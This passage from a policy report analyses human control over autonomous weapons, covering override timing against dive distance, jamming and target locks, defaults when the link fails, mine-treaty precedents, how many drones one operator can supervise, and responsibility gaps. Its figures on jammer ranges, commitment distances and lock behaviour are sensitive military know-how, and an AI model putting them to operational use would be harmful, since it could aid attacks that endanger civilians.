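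A mission clock usually starts at activation, which may be long after anyone last checked the target area. If an officer checks the woods at 9:00 and launches a munition at 9:40 on a one-hour mission, it could strike as late as 10:40. That is 100 minutes after the check, and the chance that no one new has entered the woods has fallen to 43%. A rule should therefore start the clock at the last check. A timer also can't respond to new information. In the ICRC's view, a self-deactivation mechanism does not by itself fulfil the duty to take precautions, so an army may have to use a weapon it can recall if doing so is feasible.

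**Renewed approval when conditions change** comes closest to the wording of the duty, which also depends on something new becoming apparent. It suits automatic defences, where the crew would have to confirm or change the mode when friendly aircraft take off or the ship nears a shipping lane. It also suits a drone whose operator gets a warning when people appear near the target. It works only if a person or the system detects the change. Software trained to find launchers may not detect children, so approval also needs a time limit.

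Most weapons would need a combination:

| Weapon and setting | Timing rule that suits it |
|---|---|
| Remotely piloted drone over a village | Approval at the moment of strike |
| Loitering munition over woods, with an unreliable link | Maximum delay of a few minutes since the last look, and a maximum mission length |
| Munition sent after a borrowed lorry | Approval at the moment of strike, by someone who has kept the lorry in view |
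| Radar-hunting munition over remote desert, with no link | Maximum mission length, counted from the last look |
| Ship's gun in automatic mode | Renewed approval of the mode and sector at fixed intervals, and whenever friendly or civilian aircraft approach |

The table does not include the use of a munition with no link to an operator over a village, because no timing rule makes that acceptable. At the arrival rate assumed for the street, the last human look would be out of date after about half a minute, which is hardly enough time to launch the munition and reach the target.

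## Whether a person can stop the weapon

Suppose the operator has checked the woods, approved a strike on the launcher and sent a munition into its dive. A boy on a bicycle then comes down the track. Four things have to happen before impact if he is to live. The operator must notice him and decide to abort. The command must reach the munition, and the munition must still have time to turn away or disarm. An override therefore works only if

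*time to notice + time to decide + signal time + time to abort < distance to target ÷ speed*

Suppose these steps take 5, 8, 1 and 1 seconds, or 15 in total. If the munition dives at 60 metres a second and is 1,500 metres away when the boy appears, it will hit in 25 seconds, so the operator can stop it with ten seconds to spare. If it is 600 metres away, it will hit in ten seconds, five seconds before the operator can stop it. The override can save the boy only if the munition is at least 900 metres away when he appears. If a munition starts its dive at 600 metres, the override cannot save anyone who appears after the dive has begun.

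Even in the longer dive, the override helps only people who appear in the first ten of the 25 seconds. On the village street in the earlier timing example, someone arrives every ten minutes on average, so the chance that someone arrives during the dive is 4.1%. An override that never malfunctions reduces the chance of hitting a newcomer to about 2.4%. The override is worth having, but it doesn't replace a careful look beforehand.

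The 15 seconds are an assumption, and armies can shorten them. An operator with standing orders to abort whenever a person appears, without asking anyone, might decide in two seconds instead of eight. That cuts the total to nine seconds, which is just short enough to stop even the dive from 600 metres. The signal can also take longer than the assumed one second. CSIS's *Ukraine’s Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare*, a March 2025 study based on dozens of interviews, lists signal delays of two to three seconds among the difficulties Ukrainian drone pilots face. With a three-second delay and an eight-second decision, the weapon has to be at least 1,020 metres away when the boy appears.

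An abort can also kill someone, because a munition that turns away has to come down somewhere and, even disarmed, is a heavy object falling at speed. *A Taxonomy of Human-Robot Teamwork Requirements* (2026), which collects design requirements for robots that work with people, treats a safe shutdown as vital for similar reasons. But its model requirement requires only that the operator can override the automation and take partial or full manual control. It sets no time limit, so a munition diving from 600 metres could meet it even if the operator had too little time to intervene.

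### Jamming and the target lock

The controls described so far require a working radio link. Jamming breaks that link by broadcasting strong radio noise on its frequencies. CSIS describes Russia using portable jammers to protect valuable equipment within about 200 to 300 metres, and large ones to disrupt much wider areas.

A small jammer weakens the override only a little. If it blocks commands within 300 metres of the launcher, the abort command must arrive before the munition gets that close. The operator needs 14 seconds to notice the boy, decide and send the command, and the munition flies 840 metres in that time. The abort therefore works only if the boy appears when the munition is at least 1,140 metres away, which is four seconds earlier than would be necessary without the jammer. A jammer that covers several kilometres removes the override altogether.

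Drones can also lose their link to the operator without enemy jamming. The commander of Ukraine's drone forces told CSIS that friendly jamming frequently interferes with Ukrainian drones. Hills and buildings block signals as a drone descends. The Hornet, a strike drone that communicates through Starlink satellites, can lose its connection in a steep dive, according to 24 Канал's *Навіть попри те, що росіяни глушать зв'язок* (2026), a Ukrainian news report. Links therefore tend to fail in the last seconds of flight, when the operator most needs them.

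The usual answer in Ukraine is a target lock. With VGI-9, one of the most widely used systems, the pilot flies the drone to the area, finds a target on the video and activates the lock. Software then steers the drone into that target. The pilot can still make small adjustments while the link holds, but the attack goes ahead even if the link is lost.

Pavlov and Hunder, reporting for Reuters in November 2025, interviewed a Ukrainian pilot, call sign Mex, who had attacked what appeared to be a Russian tank 20 kilometres away. "Without the additional guidance, we simply could not hit it," he said. By then Ukraine had introduced dozens of such guidance systems, some of them in thousands of drones, and Russia had deployed the technology too. According to Trench Art, a site that covers military technology, large-scale use began in 2025 for small quadcopters and in 2026 for fixed-wing drones that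 strike further behind the front. The technology is also cheap, with one Ukrainian company's module costing about $50 to $100.

### How far the autonomy goes

In most of these attacks a person still chooses the target. *Mapping the MilTech War* (Kostiuk, Patiuk and colleagues, 2026), a study for the French institute Ifri, compares the lock to an aircraft's autopilot that takes over from the pilot for the final few hundred metres. At 60 metres a second, a drone covers 300 metres in five seconds, which is too little time for a person to override it even with a perfect link. *Jamming tvinger frem KI-droner i Ukraina*, by the Norwegian journalist Valle (June 2026), also describes drones that pilots fly by hand until the last stretch.

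Some software can recognise types of object as well as follow a patch of the image. Mex said his system had learned to recognise cars and motorcycles, and would adjust to a car when he placed his marker from two or three kilometres out. This helps when the marker is slightly off, but it could also shift the attack to a car he didn't mean to hit. Ukraine's defence ministry says the country's long-range drones switch from manual to autonomous control for the final approach and analyse live video to identify military equipment, according to Euromaidan Press' *How Ukraine is integrating AI into its long-range drone strike system* (2026).

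In a few attacks, apparently no one could control the weapon after launch. On 6 July 2026, a Russian Molniya drone killed a 19-year-old student and two men near a petrol station in Zaporizhzhia. Meduza's *NYT* (2026), which summarizes a New York Times investigation, reports that investigators found no antenna for contact with an operator and that none of the roughly six drones in the group was transmitting. An operator had apparently programmed the drone to fly to the petrol station, where software would pick the final target, such as a propane tank. These findings come from Ukrainian officials and experts, though the newspaper's reporters saw the wreckage of two similar drones. Semafor's *Fully autonomous Russian drone kills three Ukrainians* (2026) reports that experts believe these are the first people Russia has killed without a human in the loop.

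No one could have stopped that drone, but it is weaker evidence for an override than it looks, because an override protects only people whom the operator wants to spare. People had chosen a petrol station as the target. The Insider reports that the drone failed to get round a nearby building and exploded short of the tanks. A pilot with a good link might have steered it into them and killed more people. *'Very difficult to defeat'* (Moroziuk, 2026) describes how Russian pilots use small drones to stalk Ukrainian civilians on their way to work, and these pilots can see their victims clearly.

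In occupied Crimea, Ukraine is testing systems that select targets independently, and no deaths have been reported so far. Small Wars Journal's *Line Crossed?* (2026) cites a New Scientist report of an earlier test. A Ukrainian manufacturer said that, about two years before, ten quadcopters had flown towards the front near Bakhmut with instructions to destroy everything they encountered, and had killed two Russian soldiers. The test was a one-off, and the account relies on the manufacturer's word.

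In other systems, onboard software takes over only when the link fails. *Stop Saying "AI"* (2026) observes that these often aren't properly "autonomous" weapons. The Geneva group's characterization would cover such a drone if its software can then find another truck, but not if it can only finish attacking the truck the pilot locked onto.

### What the success rates measure

CSIS reports that autonomous navigation raises the success rate of drone strikes from around 10–20% to around 70–80%. The figures come from interviews, and CSIS says several people from different Ukrainian military organisations and companies agreed on them. Some of those companies sell the systems, and no published strike records support the figures.

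CSIS describes the improvement as three to four times, but its ranges allow anything from 3.5 to eight. The comparison also depends on the pilot. The same study puts highly skilled pilots at 30 to 50% without the software, so their gain would be smaller but still large, at 1.4 to 2.7 times.

"Success" here means striking within what operators call a reasonable radius of the target. A drone that locks on to the farm lorry and hits it would presumably count as a success. The figures therefore show why armies want the technology but give almost no information about whom it kills by mistake.

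They do support one argument that it protects people. CSIS reports that a target that used to take eight or nine drones now often takes one or two. Drones that miss still land somewhere with their explosives, so with fewer misses, fewer will land in villages.

### The case for and against requiring a link

Requiring a working link up to impact would let the enemy protect the launcher with a jammer, as would requiring approval for each strike. But without a link, nobody can stop the weapon if the boy appears or if the soldiers beside the launcher put their hands up.

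The inequality gives a reason to divide the flight into two parts, though both sides tend to treat it as a whole. In the last 900 metres, on the assumed figures, the operator can no longer save a newcomer. Requiring a link there protects hardly anyone, and dropping the requirement lets the weapon continue despite the small jammers that armies mount on their equipment. Further out, losing the link matters more because the operator can still use it to save people.

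How much this matters depends on how far away the target is when the operator locks it. CSIS puts the range of automatic target recognition at about one kilometre on average in combat and two kilometres in the best conditions. One Ukrainian kit can operate autonomously from up to three kilometres away. The table shows the case where the link fails immediately after the lock, using the arrival rates from the timing example.

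| Distance at lock | Time to impact at 60 m/s | Chance someone arrives, village street | Chance someone arrives, woods |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 km | 17 seconds | 2.7% | 0.2% |
| 2 km | 33 seconds | 5.4% | 0.5% |
| 3 km | 50 seconds | 8.0% | 0.7% |

In the woods, finishing the attack blind adds little risk. On the street, a commander who accepts at most a 5% risk would have to forbid locks beyond about 1.8 kilometres. These numbers exclude anyone the operator missed in a blurred picture.

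Armies can also keep the link between operator and weapon working despite jamming. Fibre-optic drones receive commands through a cable they trail, so there is no radio signal to jam. According to Vivdych's *20% to 70%* (2026), they now make up 70% of the drones that Ukraine's National Guard uses, up from about a fifth. Russia puts mesh networks in its long-range drones so they can pass signals to one another. A weapon can also switch to a back-up channel. In *Resilient Control Loops in Autonomous Vehicles Under Adversarial Jamming* (2026), a mobile robot that did this recovered its link in 141 milliseconds on average, which is negligible compared with the eight seconds a person may take to decide. However, the researchers used one simple jammer and have not yet tested one that follows the link to its new frequency.

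So the risk of jamming is a weaker excuse than it was in 2022, at least within reach of a fibre-optic cable. A rule could reasonably expect an army to use a fibre-optic drone over a village if it has one that can do the job. Beyond the cable's reach, the objection is still largely valid.

### What the weapon does when the link fails

Since links fail so often, the default on loss of link will govern many real attacks. Four defaults are possible:

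| Default | Use under jamming | If a civilian appears after the link fails | Other problems |
|---|---|---|---|
| Continue searching and attacking | Full | The strike goes ahead, perhaps on a target no person has seen | Anyone's jammer can turn a supervised weapon into an unsupervised one |
| Continue only against the target a person chose | Good, if the lock came first | The strike goes ahead, usually within a minute | The lock may slip to a similar object |
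| Return | None | The civilian is safe from the strike | The drone needs enough battery and may lead the enemy to its crew |
| Become harmless | None | The civilian is safe from the blast, though the drone may still fall on someone | The enemy can collect the drone, and children can find its explosives |

The first default is the hardest to justify over populated land. An operator may have accepted a wide search area because they expected to use the video link to reject bad targets one by one. If the link fails, the search area is still wide, but the operator can no longer reject targets.

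Continuing only against a chosen target is much better, because a person's judgement about that object is seconds old. 24 Канал reports that in Operation Spiderweb in June 2025, Ukrainian drones hidden in lorries near Russian air bases lost their signal, continued along programmed routes and struck their assigned targets. This default is close to ideal for a parked bomber, which can't surrender or become a civilian object. It is poorly suited to a soldier on foot, who can surrender in the 17 seconds after a lock from one kilometre. A stricter default for weapons aimed at people would make sense even if one rejects the ICRC's proposed complete ban on autonomous ones.

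The default also needs a condition for when the weapon loses its lock. If smoke hides the truck and the software loses track of it, the weapon shouldn't be free to lock on to the next truck-shaped object, because it would then be choosing a target, even if its manual describes the function differently.

Many of these drones are built for one-way trips, so becoming harmless suits them better than returning. The military loses the strike, though, and the enemy can study the intact drone to learn how it works. Ukrainian companies encrypt their drones' onboard software for that reason.

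VGI-9 offers a middle option. A pilot who sees the signal weakening can switch on a "cruise control" that holds the drone's height, speed and direction, so that it crosses the jammed area and comes back under control on the other side. The drone does not attack in the meantime. This is probably the best default while the weapon is still searching for a target, provided a timer makes it harmless if the link never returns.

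### Mines as a precedent

States have written numerical rules before for weapons that nobody can call back. The Hague Convention VIII of 1907 dealt with contact mines at sea, which explode when a ship touches them. Besides setting the one-hour limit for unanchored mines, it banned anchored mines that did not become harmless as soon as they broke loose, and torpedoes that did not become harmless after missing. Each rule sets a default for a weapon its user no longer controls, and a mine that broke its cable was the closest 1907 equivalent of a drone that loses its control link.

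*1907 Hague Convention VIII*, a law journal article on the convention's history, concludes that the convention shaped the customary law on sea mines, but finds that it has never strictly applied in any war since its adoption. It bound states only in wars where every belligerent was a party. It also covers only contact mines, which effectively leaves out modern influence mines that react to a ship's magnetism or noise. A drone rule that named radio links would similarly risk leaving out newer weapons as soon as armies changed to something else, so it should refer to any loss of the ability to command the weapon.

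The figures people usually cite come from the CCW's 1996 mine protocol, *Amended Protocol II*. Its Technical Annex requires that no more than 10% of activated mines fail to self-destruct within 30 days. Each mine must also have a back-up self-deactivation feature, such as a battery that runs flat, so that no more than one in 1,000 still functions as a mine after 120 days. The 10% limit applies to mines that have not blown themselves up, some of which may already be dead, although it is often described as the share still active after 30 days.

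If an army scatters 10,000 such mines, up to 1,000 can still be intact after a month under the limits, but no more than ten can still work after four months. If the first mechanism only just meets its limit, the back-up has to disable 99% of the mines that the first one missed. Two mechanisms can thus meet a strict standard together that neither would meet alone, as long as a single fault doesn't disable both.

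The figures apply only to anti-personnel mines that are delivered remotely or laid outside marked and guarded fields. UNODA's summary, *CCW Amended Protocol II*, describes the rule more broadly, saying that mines delivered by aircraft, artillery or missiles must have both mechanisms. Remotely delivered anti-vehicle mines need comparable mechanisms only "to the extent feasible". States later tried and failed to agree on limits to the active life of anti-vehicle mines.

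It is hard to establish how well the limits worked. The protocol entered into force on 3 December 1998 and has 107 parties, according to the United Nations' *Protocol on Prohibitions or Restrictions on the Use of Mines*. It let a state defer compliance for older mines until nine years after that date, and the Dutch government's treaty database records that Belarus invoked this clause in 2004. States have to report on how they meet the technical requirements, but they do not have to publish how many mines fail. Most parties also joined the 1997 ban on anti-personnel mines, so the standard applied to few mines.

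The annex is a standard for design and construction, so mines that fail more often in the field don't by themselves prove a breach. Tests can greatly underestimate field failures, as they did for Israel's M85 bomblets, which had a self-destruct mechanism but still left far more duds in Lebanon in 2006 than predicted.

Drones could use the same two-layer structure as mines, but with stricter limits. A drone that keeps working past its deadline can fly on to the next village, whereas a mine stays where it is. A ten per cent failure rate is far too high for the first layer, and the deadlines should be in minutes.

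### Options for specifying an override

The easiest rule to write requires only a way to abort. *Autonomous Cyber Weapons as AI-Enabled Digital Harms* (2026) proposes a graded version for cyber weapons. A system scores 0 if it has no abort path, 0.5 if the path depends on a channel that may be unavailable in operation, and 1 if a designated operator can abort at any time. This scale distinguishes a radio link that the enemy can jam from one that stays available. But a munition diving from 600 metres on a fibre-optic cable would score 1 even though its operator couldn't abort in time to save the boy.

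A rule based on the inequality would catch that. The manufacturer would state the signal and abort times, and the army would measure how long its operators take to notice and decide. Together, these times give a commitment distance for each speed, which is 900 metres in the example. Just before the weapon reaches that distance, the operator would have to look at the target and its surroundings and confirm the attack. The phrase "in a timely manner" in the UN drafts could be read this way, but the wording doesn't require it. Armies would dislike publishing the distance because an enemy could use it to place jammers, but they could give it to reviewers in confidence.

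The rule could also set a minimum distance for starting the dive, or a maximum speed. At 40 metres a second, the munition takes 15 seconds to cover 600 metres, which is just the time the operator needs. A slower munition is easier to shoot down, so commanders would accept a speed limit more readily against a lone launcher than against a defended one.

Whatever the distance, the rule must specify what happens if the link fails before the operator has confirmed. The munition over the woods might fly on without attacking for two minutes, then disarm and come down in a field that the commander chose before launch. If the link fails after confirmation, it could finish the attack on the launcher, but only while the lock holds. For use over the village street, the commander would need a cable link or a different weapon.

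## How many weapons one person can supervise, and who answers for them

An operator supervising one munition over the woods can spend the whole flight looking for bystanders, such as a boy on a bicycle, but an operator supervising six has to choose where to look. Engineers call this work supervisory control. The machines fly themselves, and the operator checks on them now and then, gives them new orders and steps in when something goes wrong.

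Armies like the idea of one person supervising many weapons because crews are scarce. *Automation Architecture for Single Operator, Multiple UAV Command and Control* (Cummings, Bruni and colleagues, 2007) notes that a Predator drone needed a crew of two, and describes efforts to reverse that ratio so that one person controls many aircraft.

### The fan-out formula

The computer scientists Olsen and Wood, in *Fan-out*, use that word for the number of robots one person can operate. A simple version of the formula is

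*fan-out = (time a machine can be left alone ÷ time needed to attend to it) + 1*

Suppose a drone can search alone for 120 seconds before an operator must spend 30 seconds on it. During those 120 seconds, the operator can attend to four other drones, so the fan-out is 5.

This assumes that the operator turns to each drone the moment it needs help. In practice, two drones may need help at once, or the operator may not notice that one does. *Predicting Controller Capacity in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs* (Cummings and Mitchell, 2008) therefore adds waiting time to the time needed for attention. If each drone waits 30 seconds per cycle, the fan-out falls to 120 ÷ 60 + 1 = 3.

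Even that is an upper limit. Cummings and Mitchell cite studies in which people did significantly worse once they were busy more than 70% of the time. An operator would be busy 100% of the time with five of these drones, 80% with four and 60% with three, so staying below 70% also limits the operator to three.

For a weapon, the average matters less than the worst moment. The munition that dived from 1,500 metres in the earlier example left its operator ten seconds to spare. Suppose the boy appears at the start of the dive while the operator is busy with another drone, and the operator finishes that task first. The delay could be anything from zero to 30 seconds, and two times out of three it is longer than ten. An operator with three drones spends 40% of the time on the other two, so the override would come too late in about 27% of the cases where the boy appears at the start of the dive.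 With five drones, the figure rises to about 53%.

A rule could avoid most of this by requiring the operator to watch a munition and nothing else once it starts its dive. That would limit each operator to one attack at a time, however many drones are searching.

### What operators managed in experiments

Cummings and Mitchell tested their formula on 12 people, nine of them serving or trainee officers. Each supervised four simulated drones that were attacking air defences. Three people used each of four versions of the software. In the most automated version, the drones armed and fired by themselves unless the operator vetoed the action within 30 seconds.

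Drones that needed help waited 264 seconds on average when the operator was free but hadn't noticed, compared with 35 seconds when they were only queuing for a busy operator. Counting all the waiting cut the estimated fan-out (the number of drones one operator can control) by 36% in the most automated version and by up to 67% in the others.

Only three people tested each version, and the simulation ran several times faster than a real mission, so these numbers are too weak to write into a rule. The more useful finding is that most of the waiting came from problems users hadn't noticed, so making problems obvious would have helped more than a faster interface. Software that offers too much help can also distract. One version warned of upcoming busy periods, and its users became so absorbed in adjusting the schedule that they lost track of the drones.

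Cummings, Bruni and colleagues compared earlier experiments, nearly all on simulated aircraft or missiles, and recorded the largest number that one person had handled effectively in each experiment.

| What the person did | Most machines handled |
|---|---|
| Navigated a drone and worked its camera without help | 1 |
| The same, with an autopilot or sound alerts | 2 |
| Approved plans that software proposed for combat drones | 4 |
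| Supervised drones attacking air defences | 5 |
| Set goals for search munitions that coordinated among themselves | 8 |
| Directed air traffic with computer advice | 11 |
| Sent Tomahawk missiles in flight to new targets | 12 |

One person can supervise more weapons when each one needs less from them. Tomahawks fly themselves, so their operators only had to reassign them, and even then performance dropped significantly at 16 missiles. Most of these studies also relied on experts to judge whether the operator had coped, and didn't count mistakes in a way that allows comparison. A finding that an operator "handled" a given number of weapons is therefore weak evidence that the farm lorry would be safe. In one of the combat-drone studies, operators grew so used to the software's usually correct proposals that they attacked more things that weren't targets.

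Cummings and other researchers modeled how many drones one person can supervise, counting missed targets and delays against performance. The best number was two to four, and performance declined significantly beyond about five.

*Supervising and Controlling Unmanned Systems* (Porat, Oron-Gilad and colleagues, 2016), a study of experienced military drone operators, gives the best evidence that the number of drones one person can supervise depends on the task. With a good display, one operator could monitor the technical health of about 15 drones, and felt a loss of control when the 17th arrived. But when ten operators each had to use three drones to guard a building, follow a suspicious vehicle and scan a shoreline, seven quit before the four-minute scenarios ended.

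With better tools, one operator could later manage three drones on a simpler task, watching vehicles enter and leave a building. Operators working alone with those tools missed 3% of the vehicles, while teams of three missed 1%. With four drones, single operators felt lost, and some ignored the fourth video. Members of larger teams kept reporting the same vehicles as each other and spent a long time talking.

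Checking a fuel gauge is closer to the first task, and checking for children is closer to the second. A manufacturer's claim that one operator can supervise 15 drones may be true for checking fuel but not for checking for children.

### Swarms

A swarm is a group of drones that coordinate with one another, so the operator can give orders to the group. The largest published tests were exercises in mock towns, held under a programme of DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency. *From Warfighting Needs to Robot Actuation* (2023) describes one that tested whether a single operator could command more than 150 vehicles. According to Oregon State University, the commander picked and slightly adjusted a "play", as a quarterback does in American football, and nobody steered individual vehicles.

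*Can A Single Human Supervise A Swarm of 100 Heterogeneous Robots?* (Adams, Hamell and Walker, 2023) found that the swarm commander's estimated workload often crossed the threshold for overload. However, Adams says in The Engineer's *100-strong swarm of autonomous robots can be controlled by one person* that this lasted only a few minutes at a time and that the commander completed the missions.

That result is impressive for moving robots around a town but less reassuring for weapons, because a munition's dive takes 25 seconds and several dives could begin and end within a few minutes of overload. Completing the mission also doesn't show that the commander would have spotted a wrong target.

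Armed forces and companies have since moved towards using such groups:

- Gosselin-Malo (2025), in *Sweden unveils drone swarm to be paired with ground troops*, describes a demonstration video in which ten quadcopters fly in formation and send pictures to operators on the ground.
- The French company Thales has begun flight trials of a system that lets drones work together under one operator, according to Aviation Week's *Thales Readies Drone Swarming System In Trials*.
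- The Israeli manufacturer Aeronautics says it has demonstrated one operator controlling several drones (Aviation Week's *Aeronautics Demos Single-User Multi-UAV Operations*).
- In November 2026, the US Army held a live-fire demonstration in Germany that included coordinated drone strikes, as Singsit (2026), in *US Army tests drone swarms and armed ground vehicles in Germany*, reports.

Flying ten drones together shows that the software can coordinate them. An army would have to test separately whether the operator would notice that one of them had locked on to a lorry. If one person looks at ten videos in turn for six seconds each, every drone goes unwatched for 54 seconds at a time, which is at least twice as long as a whole dive takes.

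The size of a swarm also changes as drones crash or new ones arrive. In *Effects of Swarm Size Variability on Operator Workload*, Hunt, Landowska and colleagues (2026) showed seven-second clips of 4 to 24 drones in four colours to 34 members of the public. One drone vanished partway through each clip, and the viewer had to name its colour. Accuracy changed little when the number of drones rose or fell by two between clips, but it fell after increases of eight or more and improved after decreases of that size.

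Hunt and colleagues acknowledge that their participants were untrained and that software could do the task for them, so the study is weak evidence of how many drones a soldier can manage. It does suggest an easy precaution when an operator has to take over a colleague's drones, which is to transfer them a few at a time or have them hold fire until the operator has caught up. Hunt and colleagues also cite earlier work that found it impractical to set one maximum swarm size for all tasks.

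### Why attention fades when little goes wrong

Even an operator who isn't overloaded can stop paying attention when mistakes are rare. Suppose the software picks a wrong target once in 200 attacks and an operator watches ten attacks a shift. The operator will see a mistake about once in 20 shifts. On all the other shifts, checking carefully doesn't change the result, so the operator's attention drifts. The operator also gets little practice in recognizing mistakes. This inattention differs from automation bias because the operator may not have looked at the software's choice at all.

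Better software makes this worse in one respect, because an operator may serve for years without seeing a mistake if the software errs once in 2,000 attacks.

Cummings and Mitchell note that boredom can reduce an operator's awareness, as overload can. But their experiment offers little evidence of boredom, since unnoticed problems accounted for a larger share of the waiting time in the busy sessions (72%) than in the quiet ones (63%). Porat and colleagues did see a hint of it. Two operators who shared two drones called the mission calm to the point of boredom, and they did no better than one operator with good tools, who found it challenging but not overwhelming.

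Shorter watches are a safer way to keep operators alert than giving them more drones. So are the planted test cases described earlier, which give operators something to find. Adding drones seems a poor remedy because it fills the time with other work and creates queues.

### The responsibility gap

If an operator fails to notice a wrong strike because eleven other drones needed attention, it seems unfair to put all the blame on the operator. The philosopher Robert Sparrow argued in 2007 that with a sufficiently autonomous weapon there may be nobody it would be fair to blame.

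Sparrow considered who could be held responsible when a weapon that learns chooses the wrong target. He argued that the programmers can't foresee its every choice and may have warned that it would sometimes choose badly. The commander ordered the mission but didn't choose the target and couldn't have predicted the choice. Punishing the machine makes no sense, because it can't suffer. Philosophers call this lack of a responsible person a responsibility gap. Sparrow added the moral premise that a war can be just only if someone can be held responsible for the deaths in it, and concluded that using such weapons would be wrong.

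The usual reply is that commanders and states already answer for the weapons they use. An officer who orders shelling answers for that decision even though shells scatter. A state must also make reparation when its forces break the law of war, whichever soldier or machine was involved. The legal scholar Mark Roorda argued that commanders who follow procedures such as NATO's for choosing targets and weapons will use an autonomous weapon only where it behaves as they intend. If they use it elsewhere, he argued, they are to blame.

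States broadly took this position in Geneva. The September draft recognized that accountability cannot pass to machines. Peru's delegate specifically supported that provision, according to the United Nations transcript. Campaigners agree with this provision but think it isn't enough. Stop Killer Robots' *Box V* (2026), a statement to the March session, argues that people can be meaningfully accountable only if they have meaningful control.

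I think the campaigners have a point about individuals, though not about states.

A state can pay compensation regardless of what its officers knew. A criminal conviction usually requires proof of knowledge or intention, and a rule that only names the commander as responsible can't prove either.

### Tracking and tracing

Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018), two philosophers at Delft University of Technology, tried to work out what kind of control would prevent the gap. In *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*, they extended theories of when people are responsible for their own actions to actions that people carry out through machines. They set two necessary conditions for such control.

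The first is tracking, which means that the system must respond to the human moral reasons relevant in the circumstances and to the facts that bear on them. If children arrive at the target, that should change what the weapon does. Getting the right answer by luck isn't enough. The philosophers give the example of software that was good at telling photographs of wolves from photographs of huskies. Someone then realized that it was looking for snow in the background, so it would have classified a husky in the snow as a wolf.

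The second is tracing. At least one person involved in designing or using the system must understand, or be in a position to understand, what the system can do and what effects it may have. The same person must also be in a position to understand that others may rightly blame them for those effects. This understanding can come well before the harm, just as a drunk driver is responsible for a crash because of the earlier decision to drink.

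Neither condition requires anyone to be watching at the moment of the strike. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven agree with Roorda on that, but they doubt that existing procedures are enough. A commander would need knowledge that doesn't come with rank, such as whether the enemy could tamper with the software, whether staff could deactivate the drone at once and how well its operators were trained.

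### A wrongful strike by one drone in a swarm

Suppose twelve drones search the woods for the launcher, and the seventh destroys the farm lorry and kills its driver. The engineers knew their software confused pipes with launch tubes, but they only noted this in the manual and assumed that commanders would act on it. The commander accepted responsibility for the attack but, after a short course, believed the software could tell pipes from launch tubes. The operator had taken over the swarm from another unit a minute earlier and was looking at the third drone.

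The commander had reasons to attack launchers and spare farm vehicles, but the drone responded to long tubes on a truck, the equivalent of the snow. The drone fails the tracking condition if it would attack any truck with pipes on it. One mistake doesn't settle whether it fails, because Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven allow a reasonable threshold for reliability.

The tracing condition fails more clearly. The engineers understood the weapon but didn't expect to answer for its use. The commander did expect to answer for it, but misunderstood the weapon. The operator had no time to learn anything. The two philosophers find a responsibility gap in a very similar case.

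Sparrow could cite the strike to support his argument, and a defender of existing law could reply that the state owes the driver's family compensation and that the army can discipline a commander who didn't read the manual. Both would be partly right. But the gap in responsibility here comes more from poor training than from autonomy, and the army could have closed it before launch. If the commander had known about the pipes and sent the drones to a district full of farmers anyway, the death would be attributable to that decision.

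A swarm can also produce a harder case. Suppose the third drone mislabelled the lorry and passed the label to the seventh, which attacked from an angle where its own camera couldn't see the load. The engineers had tested each drone but never this exchange between them. If no one could reasonably have foreseen the error, Sparrow's argument applies fully. But if someone approved the swarm without testing how its drones share targets, that person could fairly be blamed.

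A strike can meet both conditions and still be unlawful. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven accept that a commander who knowingly uses an indiscriminate weapon for an unlawful attack may satisfy both. The conditions make it possible to blame that commander, which has some value, but they don't protect the people the drones attack.

### Options for specifying supervision

#### A maximum number of weapons per operator

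A limit on how many weapons one person supervises is the easiest limit to check. The experiments suggest starting at two to four weapons per person where the operator has to judge what the cameras show. A higher number might be reasonable over open sea. The rule should base the number on tests of trained crews doing the actual task during the busiest phase of a mission, and the tests should measure how many wrong targets the crews catch. The rule must also count each drone that can attack. Otherwise a manufacturer could call a hundred drones one weapon system and comply with a limit of one.

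#### A maximum rate of engagements

A cap on the number of weapons one person supervises does little if three drones can attack every few seconds. A limit on engagements per hour can be calculated from the time each review takes. If each review takes ten minutes and the operator should be busy no more than 70% of the time, one person can approve four engagements an hour. With two-minute reviews the limit is 21, and with 20-second reviews it is 126.

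ARI, an American AI policy group, proposes a much looser limit: a minimum of five seconds before each lethal decision on people or vehicles. It exempts systems that shoot down incoming rockets and shells, where the projectile's flight limits the time available. A five-second minimum would prevent fire at machine speed but still allow 720 decisions an hour, and the operator in the override example needed 13 seconds to notice the boy and decide.

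#### A named responsible commander

The UN text's clause on a responsible chain of command doesn't specify who in the chain must understand the weapon. A rule based on the tracing condition would require one named person to meet both parts of it, and to sign a statement before launch that they know the weapon's main failures and accept responsibility for using it in that location.

The name of the person responsible has to stay correct during the mission. In a Marine Corps test in May 2026, troops launched a small drone from the ground and then passed control to operators in a helicopter miles away (Sampson, 2026, *US Marine Corps tests using helicopter as mobile drone command center*). In a handover like this, each side could believe the other is watching. The rule could keep the first operator responsible until the second confirms control and has looked at the target area, and forbid attacks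 during the handover. Porat and colleagues warn that switching between drones or video feeds can make operators lose track of what is going on, so the second operator needs more than a few seconds to take over.

#### Training standards

A required number of training hours is easy to record but is weak evidence of competence. Cummings and Mitchell used a better requirement. After 90 to 120 minutes of training, their participants had to complete a practice mission with no more than two planning or targeting mistakes. An army could require a similar test that includes wrong targets, failed links and sudden changes in the number of drones. Commanders should take a version of the test too, since the commander in the example caused more of the trouble than the operator did. A major software update should require a new test.

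#### Rest rules

In the first experiment by Porat and colleagues, operators had to compare five drones' readings with a paper checklist and found the work exhausting in less than an hour. Fatigue also contributed to the attack on the hospital in Kunduz. An hour is a reasonable starting point for the length of a watch when people must judge targets from video, though no experiment described here establishes the right length, and better displays would probably allow longer watches. Duty rosters would show whether the army kept to the limit.

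These limits increase the number of operators needed. If each operator supervises three drones, twelve drones need four operators, or eight if they alternate hour by hour. Eight is still a third of the crew that twelve Predators needed, but it is far more people per machine than one commander supervising a hundred robots.

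## Human control over the use of nuclear weapons

Armies that would resist paying for eight drone operators accept far more people and checks around nuclear weapons, because one mistaken decision could kill millions. States also agree more readily on the principle of human control over these weapons. *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) reports that seven of the nine nuclear-armed states, all except Israel and North Korea, have said in some form that humans will control decisions to use nuclear weapons. The promises differ in how much of the process they cover.

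### What the states have promised

The American Nuclear Posture Review of October 2022 promised to keep a human "in the loop" for all actions "critical to informing and executing" a president's decision to start or stop using nuclear weapons. That summer, the United States, Britain and France had jointly promised "human control and involvement" for the same kinds of action.

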